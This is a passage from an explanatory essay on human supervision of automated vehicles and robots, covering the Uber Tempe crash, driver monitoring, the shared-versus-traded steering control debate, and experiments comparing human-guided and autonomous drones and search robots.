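Professional test drivers can stop watching too. On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. One employee sat behind the wheel as a backup. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video.

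The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. It discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its designers also had not provided for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action to avoid reacting to false alarms. The audible alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

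No driver in any of the take-over experiments could have responded to that warning in time. The operator needed to be watching already, but she had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the centre console, where a phone was streaming a television programme. She looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid hitting Herzberg or to reduce the force of the collision.

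The National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency. Uber had earlier put two people in each test car and then removed one. A camera filmed the operator, but the company rarely checked the recordings. Uber's software also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. Bainbridge's paper anticipates most of these problems. Uber had given one person a monotonous job with little to do, and designed the software on the assumption that the person would do it perfectly.

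The crash shows how several protections can fail together when each depends on somebody else paying attention. We can't tell from one crash how often backup drivers fail, and many test drivers have prevented collisions that never reached an investigator.

### Partial automation in privately owned cars

At Level 2, the driver is supposed to watch the road constantly, so there may be no warning when the software makes a mistake. According to Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, some earlier studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on, while others did not. Automation can even improve situation awareness in drivers who have a reason to stay alert, because steering no longer takes up their attention.

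Crash data are a better test of the overall effect, but drivers choose when to use these systems, mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent. Comparing miles with the system on and off would make the automation look safer than it is. Insurers can instead compare cars that have the system with similar cars that don't. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence from Nissan and BMW records that partial automation prevented crashes. Simpler features such as automatic emergency braking have a much better record of preventing them. They act only in an emergency and don't encourage the driver to stop driving the rest of the time.

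Little evidence of a benefit doesn't mean that the systems are harmful. Steering assistance may prevent some crashes while inattention causes others, or drivers may use the systems too little to affect the totals. But any benefit in the insurance results is much smaller than Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes.

Some Level 2 cars let drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they keep watching the road. One such system, Ford's BlueCruise, works on selected highways and uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. In early 2024, Ford cars using it hit stationary vehicles at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. In January 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, moved its investigation to a more detailed stage after finding that the system had limitations in detecting stationary vehicles in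 some conditions. An attentive driver is supposed to catch such failures, but may have little time to do so at highway speed in the dark.

### Whether driver monitoring helps

Older systems check for attention by measuring force on the steering wheel. In 2016, a Tesla driver in Florida died when his car ran into the side of a truck, after he had ignored several warnings to hold the wheel. As with the plant operator's log, a driver can satisfy this kind of check without paying attention, for example by resting a hand on the wheel while reading a message.

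Cameras come closer to measuring attention. They can detect that a driver has looked down for several seconds or has closed both eyes, and the car can then sound an alarm or slow down. Liang and colleagues rate visual attention as a strong predictor of a delayed response, although they class the evidence as still emerging. They also note that poor light or an obstructed view can prevent the camera from working. A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is facing forwards has understood the scene, and this understanding is what suffered in the 1995 experiment.

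Repeated warnings change drivers' behaviour. IIHS researchers studied 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a total of about 12,000 miles and received 3,858 warnings to pay attention. After the first week, the drivers let warnings escalate much less often. But they seemed to have learned how to stop the warnings, and the researchers did not find that they had become more attentive. The car checked for attention through the steering wheel, and the drivers might have found this harder to do with a system that used a good camera.

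These safeguards vary widely in quality. In 2024, IIHS rated 14 partial automation systems on features such as driver monitoring and attention reminders, and gave 11 of them its lowest grade. Cameras are probably worth having, since a long glance away from the road is dangerous and fairly easy to detect. But the evidence that they prevent crashes is much weaker than the evidence that they can prompt a driver to look up. Cameras also help only if a person or system responds to what they record, which did not happen with Uber's video. Some engineers would avoid depending on reminders by having the driver and the automation steer together the whole time.

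### Watching from a distance

Remote supervisors have less information than drivers because they can't feel the vehicle move or hear what is around it. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested whether vibrations could replace some of the missing information. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University in England watched a simulated self-driving car and drone through four camera views. After about ten seconds, a tone sounded and up to three other vehicles converged on the one they were watching. Participants pressed a key when they were ready and reported how many vehicles had approached, where they were and the order in which they came.

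In some trials, participants also wore a vest with 40 small motors. A vibration on the back indicated the direction of an approaching vehicle. For the drone, an extra vibration on the upper chest meant the threat was above, and one on the abdomen meant it was below. In other trials, the researchers turned the screens off and participants relied on the vest alone.

After each trial, participants rated their own situation awareness. The score was the sum of their ratings for understanding and available attention, minus their rating for the demands of the situation. With cameras alone, it averaged 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone. Participants also rated the drone as more work. The difference is unsurprising, since threats could come from eight positions around the car but from 14 around the drone, at three heights. Adding the vest raised the drone score to 21.5 without a detectable increase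 in workload.

The average self-rating for the drone was the same with the vest alone, when the screens were dark, as with the vest and cameras together. This is a reason for caution about the ratings, because self-ratings of this kind tend to follow confidence more closely than knowledge. Someone who can't see anything probably doesn't know more about the surroundings than someone with four camera views, but may feel more confident when the task is only to count up to three vibrations.

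The experiment also couldn't test the hardest part of monitoring, which is staying attentive after an hour in which nothing goes wrong. Each trial was short, and a tone told participants when to expect trouble. The vest's vibrations were accurate because the simulator had created the threats and had their exact positions. A real vehicle could warn its supervisor only about hazards its own software had detected, and in Tempe the software first detected a person more than five seconds before it sounded an alarm.

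## Whether sharing the controls is safer than handing them over

When a Level 3 car reaches its limits, a driver who may have been reading has to take over. Engineers who favour haptic shared control would avoid that handover by having the driver and the automation steer together for the whole journey. David Abbink and Joost de Winter, two engineers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, debated this approach in front of their students for about ten years and published their arguments in 2023. Abbink thinks drivers should share the controls with the automation as long as they have to catch its mistakes. De Winter thinks sharing mostly preserves human error, and that cars should take over whatever they do better than people.

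### How the wheel pushes back

In haptic shared control, software first works out a target steering angle. Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, used software that picked a point three metres ahead on the planned path and calculated the angle that would take the car there. A motor then applied a torque, or turning force, to the steering wheel in proportion to the gap between the target and the actual angle:

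torque = *K* × (target angle − actual angle)

The stiffness, *K*, sets how hard the driver must push to overrule the automation. The researchers tested a weak setting of 5.96 newton-metres per radian and a strong one of 18.46. To hold the wheel 30 degrees away from the target, a driver would need about 3.1 newton-metres of torque at the weak setting and 9.7 at the strong one. On a wheel 38 centimetres across, that is equivalent to holding up 1.7 or 5.2 kilograms at the rim, in addition to resisting the wheel's usual self-centring force.

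A driver's arms also behave somewhat like a spring, which stiffens as the driver's grip tightens. If the arms pull towards the driver's preferred angle with stiffness *D*, the wheel settles at a weighted average:

wheel angle = (*K* × automation's target + *D* × driver's target) ÷ (*K* + *D*)

If *D* is also 5.96, weak guidance leaves the wheel halfway between the two targets, while strong guidance leaves it only about a quarter of the way from the automation's target to the driver's. This calculation leaves out the self-centring force and the time muscles take to react, but it shows that sharing is a matter of degree, ranging from the driver steering alone when *K* is zero to the automation in effect taking over when *K* is very large.

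When the driver and the automation agree, the gap is zero, so the motor doesn't push. De Winter points out that a driver therefore can't always tell by feel whether the system is on. Cars with this kind of steering assistance still need status lights, and warnings to keep hands on the wheel.

Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes only when a crash is imminent, sometimes with less than a second to go. This is traded control, because the driver does the braking at all other times. Abbink would leave it out of the debate, since it acts only when a person could no longer respond and nobody relies on it for ordinary driving. De Winter accuses him of excluding the other side's best example. Emergency braking shows that a car can usefully take control for a second, but this is little evidence that trading control works when a car steers for an hour and then needs its driver.

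### Abbink's case for sharing

Abbink blames the problems Bainbridge described on traded control more than on automation itself. He accepts that airlines trade control successfully, but their pilots have extensive training, work in pairs and usually have more time to respond than a driver does. Drivers who share the steering get continuous information through their hands. If the automation aims for the wrong place, they can feel the error and correct it without switching the system off. Abbink likes the comparison with a horse and rider, who sense each other's intentions through the reins. De Winter replies that riding takes considerable skill and may be the most dangerous of all recreations.

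Researchers often cite one small experiment in favour of sharing. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation*, Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008) had ten people drive a moving simulator along a winding road with a 50 km/h limit, using a sidestick instead of a wheel. At the end of the last run, the automation failed in a curve. Five of the drivers had been sharing control with automation that did most of the driving but left them to add some force in the bends. They all stayed on the road, although some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. The other five, who had been allowed to take their hands off the stick, all left the road.

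If five of the ten would have left the road under any arrangement, the chance that all five were in the same group would have been 1 in 126. The difference is therefore probably real, although Flemisch and colleagues called their data preliminary and advised caution.

The cause is less clear. Abbink describes the failure as silent and just before a curve, but according to the original report it happened in the curve and a warning sounded. The experiment therefore can't show that drivers feel a silent failure through their hands. It suggests that a warning in mid-curve comes too late for people who have let go. The drivers used for comparison had also handed over control completely, and a Level 2 driver who watches the road with hands close to the wheel might do better.

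### De Winter's case against it

De Winter argues that sharing the controls improves ordinary driving only slightly, and that the improvement comes in tasks such as lane-keeping, which automation already does better than people. Some of his evidence comes from *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017), in which 24 people drove a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a lane 2.2 metres wide, with cones on both sides. The drivers chose their own speed, which most earlier studies had fixed.

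Each person drove without guidance and with three types of guidance. One guided the car continuously. Another did the same but faded out between 125 and 130 km/h, and the last guided the car only when it was about to leave its lane.

| Measure | No guidance | Continuous | Fades out at high speed | Only near the lane's edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed (km/h) | 105.7 | 113.3 | 106.4 | 108.3 |
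| Average distance from lane centre (cm) | 8.7 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Share of time outside the lane | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Workload, as drivers rated it (0 to 100) | 47.8 | 32.8 | 33.3 | 42.2 |

Continuous guidance kept the car only 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane on average, though it halved the time spent outside the lane. It also led people to drive 7.6 km/h faster, which would put about 15% more energy into a crash. While the guidance worked, drivers were typically 1.9 seconds from crossing the edge of the lane despite the extra speed, compared with 1.3 seconds when they steered alone.

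Sharing the wheel evidently doesn't remove the risk of depending on the guidance, and the danger comes when the guidance reaches its limits. The course ended in a sharp bend, and the two drivers who ran widest there, by 1.4 and 0.6 metres, both had continuous guidance, although the four conditions did not differ reliably. Melman and colleagues also cite an earlier simulator study in which guidance failed just before a curve and drivers steered dangerously from side to side.

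However, the higher speed seems to be a flaw in one design rather than an unavoidable result of sharing control, since neither of the other two versions raised speed by a statistically reliable amount. With the version that faded out, 14 of the 24 drivers never reached 125 km/h and so never lost any guidance, which suggests that the prospect of losing it was enough to restrain them. The drivers were in a simulator without traffic or danger and had only about 13 minutes with each version, so these results don't show how they would drive after a year.

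De Winter also expects conflicts between driver and car. Software that predicts the driver's intentions will sometimes be wrong, and if the car begins to change lanes when the driver wants to stay in the lane, the wheel will push against the driver's hands. In one study of cars already on sale, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because it was uncomfortable, and drivers who switch the assistance off get no benefit from it. Little evidence supports Abbink's central assumption that a driver with both hands on the wheel is paying attention to the road.

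### When the car swerves for the driver

The clearest figures in the debate come from the emergency-steering experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues. They divided 48 people into three groups of 16 and had them drive a simulated car at a constant 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle came out from the right and stopped in the lane about one second ahead of the car, and the automation steered left around it.

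For one group, the system disconnected the steering wheel from the car's wheels during the manoeuvre. These drivers could feel what the automation was doing, but turning the wheel had no effect. The other two groups shared control with strong or weak guidance. Each driver met eight obstacles while the automation worked properly. In the last trial, the automation failed without warning. For half of each group it did not respond to an obstacle, and for the other half it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was no obstacle.

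| What the automation did | Collisions, driver disconnected | Collisions, strong guidance | Collisions, weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Swerved into oncoming traffic | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Startled drivers tend to resist a sudden movement of the wheel. When the automation was right, this resistance caused collisions, and weak guidance let drivers resist more. When the automation swerved the wrong way, resisting helped most of the drivers with weak guidance avoid a collision. Those with strong guidance said they had recognised the mistake but found it hard to overpower the motor in time. When the automation did nothing, the differences could be due to chance.

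De Winter used these results to estimate which arrangement would cause fewest collisions overall. Let *r* be the share of emergencies in which the automation steers correctly, *c* the collision rate when it does, and *w* the collision rate when it swerves the wrong way. Then:

expected collisions = number of emergencies × [*r* × *c* + (1 − *r*) × *w*]

With weak guidance and automation that is right 99% of the time, 1,000 emergencies would lead to 1,000 × (0.99 × 29/128 + 0.01 × 3/8), or about 228 collisions. The rest of the table uses the same formula.

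| Automation steers correctly in | Automation alone | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of emergencies | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |
| 50% | 500 | 461 | 301 |

When the automation is more than about 73% reliable, automation alone causes the fewest collisions and weak guidance the most. Below that, the order reverses. Few people would accept a car that swerved into oncoming traffic in a quarter of emergencies, so on these figures de Winter seems to have much the stronger argument.

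The collision rates for wrong steering are uncertain because each comes from only eight drivers. Three collisions out of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. That uncertainty alone could put the point at which weak guidance starts to do better than automation anywhere between about 80% and 52%.

A more serious problem is that the wrong swerves were false alarms, made when there was nothing to avoid. False alarms can occur on any stretch of road, so counting them as a share of emergencies is misleading. They should be counted per genuine emergency instead. By the same arithmetic, automation alone does better only if it makes fewer than about 36 false swerves for every 100 genuine emergencies. If a driver met one such emergency in 100,000 miles, the system would have to go more than about 275,000 miles between false swerves, a much harder standard than being right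 three times out of four when something is in the road.

The set-up also affected how well the drivers did. They were all between 20 and 30, sat in a simulator that didn't move, and could not brake. They had heard that the automation would always help them, which probably made its failure more surprising. But they also met obstacles every few minutes and were more alert to trouble than most drivers would be. A test-track experiment with 45 people in a real car found the same trade-off. Disconnecting the driver made it easier to avoid an obstacle but harder to counteract a false swerve. This trade-off probably exists on real roads too, though the 73% figure may not hold there.

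### Three arrangements in one simulator

Few experiments have directly compared sharing control with trading it. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) compared the two with 11 people in a simpler simulator, at 36 km/h. Each run had ten obstacles. The researchers hid two from the driver and another two from the automation, so the driver, the automation or both could detect each obstacle.

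In one arrangement the driver and the automation shared the wheel throughout. In another, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the last, the driver steered and the automation took over if it predicted a collision.

| Who could detect the obstacle | Hit with shared wheel | Hit with push-button handover | Hit with automatic takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
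| Only the automation | 4.5% | 6.1% | 28.8% |
| Only the driver | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| All obstacles | 1.8% | 3.0% | 6.7% |

Sharing control did best overall, with six collisions against ten for the push-button handover, out of 330 obstacles each, but a gap that small could easily be chance. The only clear difference was that automatic takeover did poorly when the driver couldn't see the obstacle. Drivers who saw an empty road often wouldn't let go of the wheel and kept the car on course for a collision.

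Automatic takeover therefore came last in this experiment, although it had come first in the emergency-steering one. The most likely reason is that the steering wheel stayed connected in this experiment, so the driver could still steer against the motor. Designers who want the car to take over in an emergency may have to prevent the driver from interfering. The driver then couldn't correct a mistake either, so whether designers should ever do this is partly a moral question.

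The experiment could not test Abbink's main reason for sharing the controls, which is that it keeps people alert over long periods. Each run lasted about 90 seconds, and the drivers knew the automation would miss two obstacles every time. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that people probably handle a rare fault quite differently from one they expect.

### Simple roads and complicated ones

Bastiaan Petermeijer, a third engineer, joined the debate to look for common ground and concluded that Abbink and de Winter had different kinds of road in mind. On a simple road, the automation can predict when it will reach its limits and give the driver plenty of warning, so trading control works well, particularly if the car can stop safely by itself. An early Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz fitted this description. It worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h, and could give ten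 seconds' notice.

On a moderately complicated road, the automation may fail unpredictably. Petermeijer would have the driver share control there, because someone already steering can correct a mistake at once. In the most complicated places, such as city centres with mixed traffic, he expected that drivers would have to switch off even shared control and steer for themselves.

Abbink had already conceded part of this. He would accept traded control once the automation was reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it was on. Shared control also has some support from a test-track study in which the automation drove uncomfortably close to a parked vehicle. With traded control, drivers took over, which switched the automation off, while with shared control they could steer the car farther from the parked vehicle but felt the wheel resist. They preferred shared control, though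 their preference doesn't show which arrangement was safer.

Petermeijer's graph of how well each arrangement would perform as roads get more complicated was hypothetical, and part of it hasn't matched later experience with robotaxis. Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record on city streets, where he expected automation to have the most difficulty. Freeways should be among the easiest roads, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from them in November 2026, a year after Waymo began carrying passengers there. These cars don't hand control to anyone inside, so their record doesn't settle whether an ordinary driver should share control with the automation or trade it back and forth. But it suggests that complexity alone is a poor guide. A car moving slowly through a busy street can usually just stop, while one that enters a closed freeway lane at speed has much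 less time. Designers may find it more useful to ask how much warning the automation can give and what happens if nobody responds.

### Choosing the moment to switch

A car can change how it shares control during a journey. In the emergency-steering paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest varying the stiffness, so that the wheel pushes hard when the automation's confidence in its plan is high and gently when it is low. This would combine the best of their results if the confidence estimate is accurate. But software that misclassifies a shadow as a pedestrian may do so with high confidence, and the wheel would then resist the driver most strongly when the driver most needed to overrule the software.

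Other researchers have tried to calculate when control should change hands. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, treat the person and the automation as a team that tries to keep its total cost as low as possible. The cost includes poor control of the vehicle and the effort of switching. Suppose the automation is in control, and let:

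- *S* be the future cost the team would save if the person took over
- *h* be the cost to the person of taking over
- *a* be the cost of having the automation request a handover
- *p* be the probability that the person will actually step in without a request

An unprompted takeover is worth attempting if *p* × *S* is greater than *h*. A request adds a penalty, *a*, but makes the handover certain, so it is worth adding if (1 − *p*) × *S* is greater than *a*. If the person is unlikely to step in, the automation should ask. With the paper's values of *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, relying on an unprompted takeover is never the best choice unless the person is at least 60% likely to step in.

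Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated drone descending to a set altitude. Its average penalty was 40.5, where lower is better. That was 6% lower than leaving the simulated person in control throughout (43.2) and 11% lower than leaving the automation in control (45.6). A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, averaged 55.3, so switching at the wrong moments was worse than never switching.

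This method treats the person's attention as part of the decision, which Petermeijer's proposal mostly leaves out. The same road might call for a request when the driver is tired and none when the driver is alert. But the test involved no people. Each descent lasted three seconds and included 1.8 changes of control on average, while real drivers in experiments have needed nearly three seconds to take over once. The method also puts only one party in control at a time, so it can improve how control is traded but can't show whether sharing it would be safer.

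Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, propose a more cautious approach for use before a car is built. They start with a detailed computer simulation of how a driver perceives, decides and acts, and have a program learn a much simpler model from it. Another program treats driving as a game and looks for a strategy that lets the automation avoid every unsafe situation, whatever the modelled driver does. If it finds none, the designers must either give the automation better information about the driver or let it do more. For example, a car that can detect early signs of inattention might only need to alert the driver gently, while one that can't may need the power to brake.

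The guarantee covers only the behaviour in the model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues propose checking each strategy against the full simulation and revising the model when it fails, but they had not yet done this in their driving example. A model would also have to include drivers who hold on to the wheel because they can't see what the car is avoiding, as several people did in the Michigan simulator.

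## Whether human guidance improves on automation alone

A driver who resists a correct swerve worsens the automation's performance, and a supervisor who overrules a good plan can do the same. On performance alone, a supervisor is worth keeping only if their corrections help more than their mistakes harm. Most experiments on supervision can't measure this because they compare one kind of supervision with another. A few have also run the automation without human guidance, including the experiment that produced the 50% improvement Cummings cites in favour of keeping a person in charge.

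### An auction among four vehicles

In *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, Cummings, How and colleagues tested OPS-USERS, a system in which one person guides a simulated helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search for moving targets and track the ones they find, and the armed drone destroys those the operator has identified as hostile.

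The vehicles' computers divide the work by auction. Each computer calculates how much a task would add to the score of its own vehicle's plan, and bids that amount:

bid = plan's score with the task − plan's score without it

If tracking a truck would raise the helicopter's score from 20 to 26 and the fixed-wing drone's from 15 to 19, the helicopter bids 6, the fixed-wing drone bids 4, and the helicopter gets the task. The computers exchange bids and repeat the process until no two vehicles have the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this took less than a second.

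Vehicles with time to spare search for new targets. The software divides the map into cells and stores the probability, *p*, that each cell contains a target nobody has found. When a vehicle's sensors cover a fraction *f* of a cell, the software updates the probability:

new *p* = old *p* × (1 − *f*)

A cell with a 40% chance of hiding a target drops to 10% once a vehicle has seen three-quarters of it. Over time, the software spreads the probability into neighbouring cells, because the targets move. Each vehicle takes the path most likely to find a target. With eight directions to choose from at each waypoint, there are about 4,000 possible paths of four waypoints and nearly 17 million of eight, so the software looks only four waypoints ahead.

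The operator identifies targets and approves missile launches but never steers the vehicles. The operator can also request a search anywhere on the map and must approve each new plan before it takes effect. A green button and a sound signal that the software has found a better plan, and a comparison screen shows how much area the plan would search and how many tasks it would complete. The operator can accept the plan, or drag in a task it leaves out and see whether the vehicles could fit that task in.

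Cummings and her co-authors set the interval between these prompts at 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants trained for about half an hour, then did a ten-minute mission at each interval. To estimate what the planner could do without guidance, the researchers had one more person do 27 missions, accepting every plan and never adding a search on their own initiative.

| Measure | People who guided the planner, compared with the person who always accepted its plans |
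|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no reliable difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | At least 20% more at every interval, and up to 50% more |
| Time spent keeping track of targets | No measurable difference |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No reliable difference |

People guiding the planner were busy for 44% of the mission on average, well below the 70% at which earlier research found that performance drops.

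### Nine people out of 31

These gains come from only nine of the 31 participants. After the experiment, Cummings and colleagues grouped participants statistically by how they had responded to the prompts. The nine reviewed new plans when prompted, as instructed, and changed about 30% of them. The other 22 ignored the prompts or only sometimes followed them. The researchers left these 22 out of the comparison because the nine had performed significantly better.

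Choosing the better performers afterwards makes human guidance look more valuable than it would be with ordinary operators. The researchers did not compare the other 22 with the obedient operator, so the average participant's contribution is unknown. By a rough calculation, if the nine found 50% more targets than the obedient operator, the rest would have had to find about 20% fewer to cancel out the average gain across all 31. If the nine found only 20% more, a shortfall of about 8% would be enough.

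The use of a single obedient operator is a smaller problem than the choice of intervals between prompts. This person had few decisions to make and usually responded to a prompt within half a second, so another obedient person would probably have had similar results. With longer intervals, the vehicles under the obedient operator searched more area, probably because they received new tasks less often and had more spare time to search. Designers could therefore have recovered much of the lost area without human guidance by having the software propose new plans every two minutes. They could not have recovered the missing targets this way, because the guided teams found more targets even at the longest interval.

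Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that operators who ignored the prompts and made rapid changes of plan at times of their own choosing increased their own workload and reduced what the vehicles achieved. These operators also tended to have more negative attitudes to drones, while people who played video games were more likely to work with the planner. Employers could select or train operators with this in mind, but the experiment doesn't show whether changing someone's attitude would improve their results.

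Operators do not reliably find the right pace themselves. In a later study with the same system, *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings let operators adjust how often the system prompted them. Most did, but the starting rate influenced the rates they chose, and the system performed worse when it started with frequent prompts.

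### Why searching improved and tracking did not

An operator looking at the whole map could see a large unsearched area that the software could miss because it was more than four waypoints away. When the operator requested a search there, the auction assigned a vehicle and the software worked out the route. People also seem to have judged well when to send vehicles back to places they had already searched, which would explain why people found more targets at the 120-second interval without covering more ground.

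Operators had much less room to improve tracking, because the software already kept track of targets 79% to 99% of the time and the operator could help only by looking for the ones it had lost. The software had to estimate how quickly each target's position was becoming uncertain and send a vehicle back before the target was lost. Destroying a hostile target followed a fixed procedure, in which the armed drone shadowed the target until the operator gave permission to fire.

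Cummings and her co-authors concluded that designers should leave tracking to the automation and identification to a person, and have the two work together on searching and attacking. The results support this division for tracking and searching, but not for attacking, because human guidance did not increase the number of targets destroyed. A person is still needed in attacks to decide whether to fire.

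This allocation also depends on the planner. The experiment ran on an office computer with a Pentium 4 processor, and a modern machine could compare much longer routes. If the planner could find the remote areas by itself, the operator would have less of an advantage. The operator would still be useful for anything the software had no data on, such as a phone call from a witness. Designers would therefore benefit more from asking what information a person could add to a particular planner than from asking whether people search better than machines.

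### Changing what the planner aims for

An operator could change the formula that scores plans instead of correcting each plan. Clare, Cummings and colleagues tried this in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* with 30 people, mostly students, using the same four vehicles. The formula could include five goals: covering new area, carrying out the operator's own search requests, tracking targets, destroying hostile ones and saving fuel. Ten people had a fixed formula, ten could prioritize one goal at a time, and ten could choose any combination. A chosen goal had a weight of 1 and the others had a weight of 0.05, except destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of 0 unless the operator chose it.

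Each person did two 20-minute missions. In one, the rules stayed the same throughout. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes, for example to keep a close watch on all targets and, as a second priority, to save fuel.

Changing the formula did not reliably improve overall performance. The three groups searched similar amounts of area and found, tracked and destroyed similar numbers of targets. People who could tick several goals had better situation awareness on some measures. For example, they more often corrected a target's identity after receiving new intelligence about it. They also rated their performance and confidence higher than the other groups, although their mission scores were similar.

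Clare and his co-authors describe a similar mismatch in an earlier study of six people planning drone missions in advance. Participants preferred the version that gave them the most control over the formula. But their plans scored best on the two criteria in their instructions, target value and mission time, when they could not change the formula. Some said afterwards that they had also considered risk, so their plans may have been better than these two criteria showed.

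When ordered to find new targets, the ten people who could choose only one goal at a time found more in the first five minutes than either of the other groups. But three of them later destroyed a target while the rules forbade it, and nobody else in the experiment did. This could be chance, since all three rule-breakers would fall in the same group about 9% of the time even if the type of control made no difference. The people limited to one goal also had to change their settings more than twice as often as those who could tick several, which gave them more opportunities for error.

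This experiment did not include a comparison operator who simply obeyed the automation. Clare and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have set the weights better than the original designers had, in which case better fixed weights might work as well as human guidance. One participant complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things".

### Robots on a real search course

*Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy in 16 Real-World Search* (2022) tested real robots, which can get caught on fences in ways that simulated vehicles don't. The robots came from a contest run by DARPA, in which teams searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks, drills and dummies representing survivors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues belonged to a team led by the Australian research agency CSIRO, which had tied for the top score in the final.

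Two operators, each with about 100 earlier runs, worked with three or four robots, some on tracks and some on four legs, on courses in Brisbane that each contained 16 objects. In the first run, the operator supervised the robots for half an hour and could steer them, set waypoints or mark priority areas. In a second run on the same course, the robots explored by themselves, but the operator still had to confirm each detected object because the recognition software produced many false alarms. Safety observers followed the robots and could stop them in an emergency.

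| Course and operator | Objects found with supervision | Objects found without |
|---|---|---|
| Course 1, first operator | 15 | 15 |
| Course 1, second operator | 16 | 13 |
| Course 2, first operator | 14 | 7 |
| Course 2, second operator | 14 | 14 |
| Course 3, first operator | 15 | 14 |
| Course 3, second operator | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

Robinson and colleagues give the total without supervision as 81, which seems to include two objects the operator confirmed just after time ran out. The supervised robots also covered 11% more ground. They needed two emergency stops or similar interventions instead of three, but that difference is too small to mean much.

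Seven of the 11 extra objects come from a single pair of runs on the second course, where an added obstacle left only a narrow gap. In the unsupervised run, one robot got through but then generated no new task and stopped exploring. The operator thought a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. But the difference was also partly due to luck, because when the robots repeated the course without supervision, they found 14 objects, as many as the supervised team. Across the six pairs, the supervised team found more objects in three and the same number in the other three.

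The pattern suggests that supervision helps little on most runs but a great deal on the occasional run that goes wrong. The average gain of 11 objects in 96 does not show this, nor would an average for any system that rarely fails. Six pairs of runs are also far too few to estimate the benefit precisely, because one more or one fewer blocked gap would change the total substantially.

Supervision also had drawbacks. Operators rated the supervised runs as more demanding, and after looking at a detection they took an average of 101 seconds to report it, compared with 31 seconds in the unsupervised runs, when they had nothing else to do. Practice may explain some of this difference, since the unsupervised run always came second and operators had already seen where the objects were. In a real rescue, a minute's delay in reporting a survivor might matter more than finding one extra backpack.

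Both operators were surprised by how well the robots did alone. One said that during an earlier run in a cave, operators had taken over because they didn't trust the automation, and had made the robots roll over and damage themselves. However, a safety observer stood near every robot in Brisbane. The operators admitted that the observers' presence reduced their stress, and it probably prevented some of the damage that unsupervised robots would have done.

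### Who should intervene

Few organisations will have operators with 100 runs of experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) used the same robot software in a simulator to test how much experience matters. They recruited 11 novices, 11 people who knew something about robotics or AI but had never used the simulator, and five experienced users. Participants watched a tracked robot explore four tunnel systems and could intervene once in each by placing waypoints. The simulation stopped when they intervened, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much area the robot would have covered.

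The robot explored significantly more after interventions by experienced and intermediate users than it did alone. Interventions by novices did not significantly increase exploration, and some reduced it. Novices tended to step in earlier, when the robot paused or came close to a wall. Experienced users gave it more time to recover and then pointed it away from the obstacle. In one tunnel system, many of the other users sent it into a narrow passage where it would struggle.

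The novices did not seem to realise this. Their average confidence rating was 7.0 out of 10, close to the experienced users' 6.8 and well above the intermediate group's 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants gave no rating, so these averages are rough. An employer who put the most confident people in charge could easily choose novices over people who knew enough to see the difficulties.

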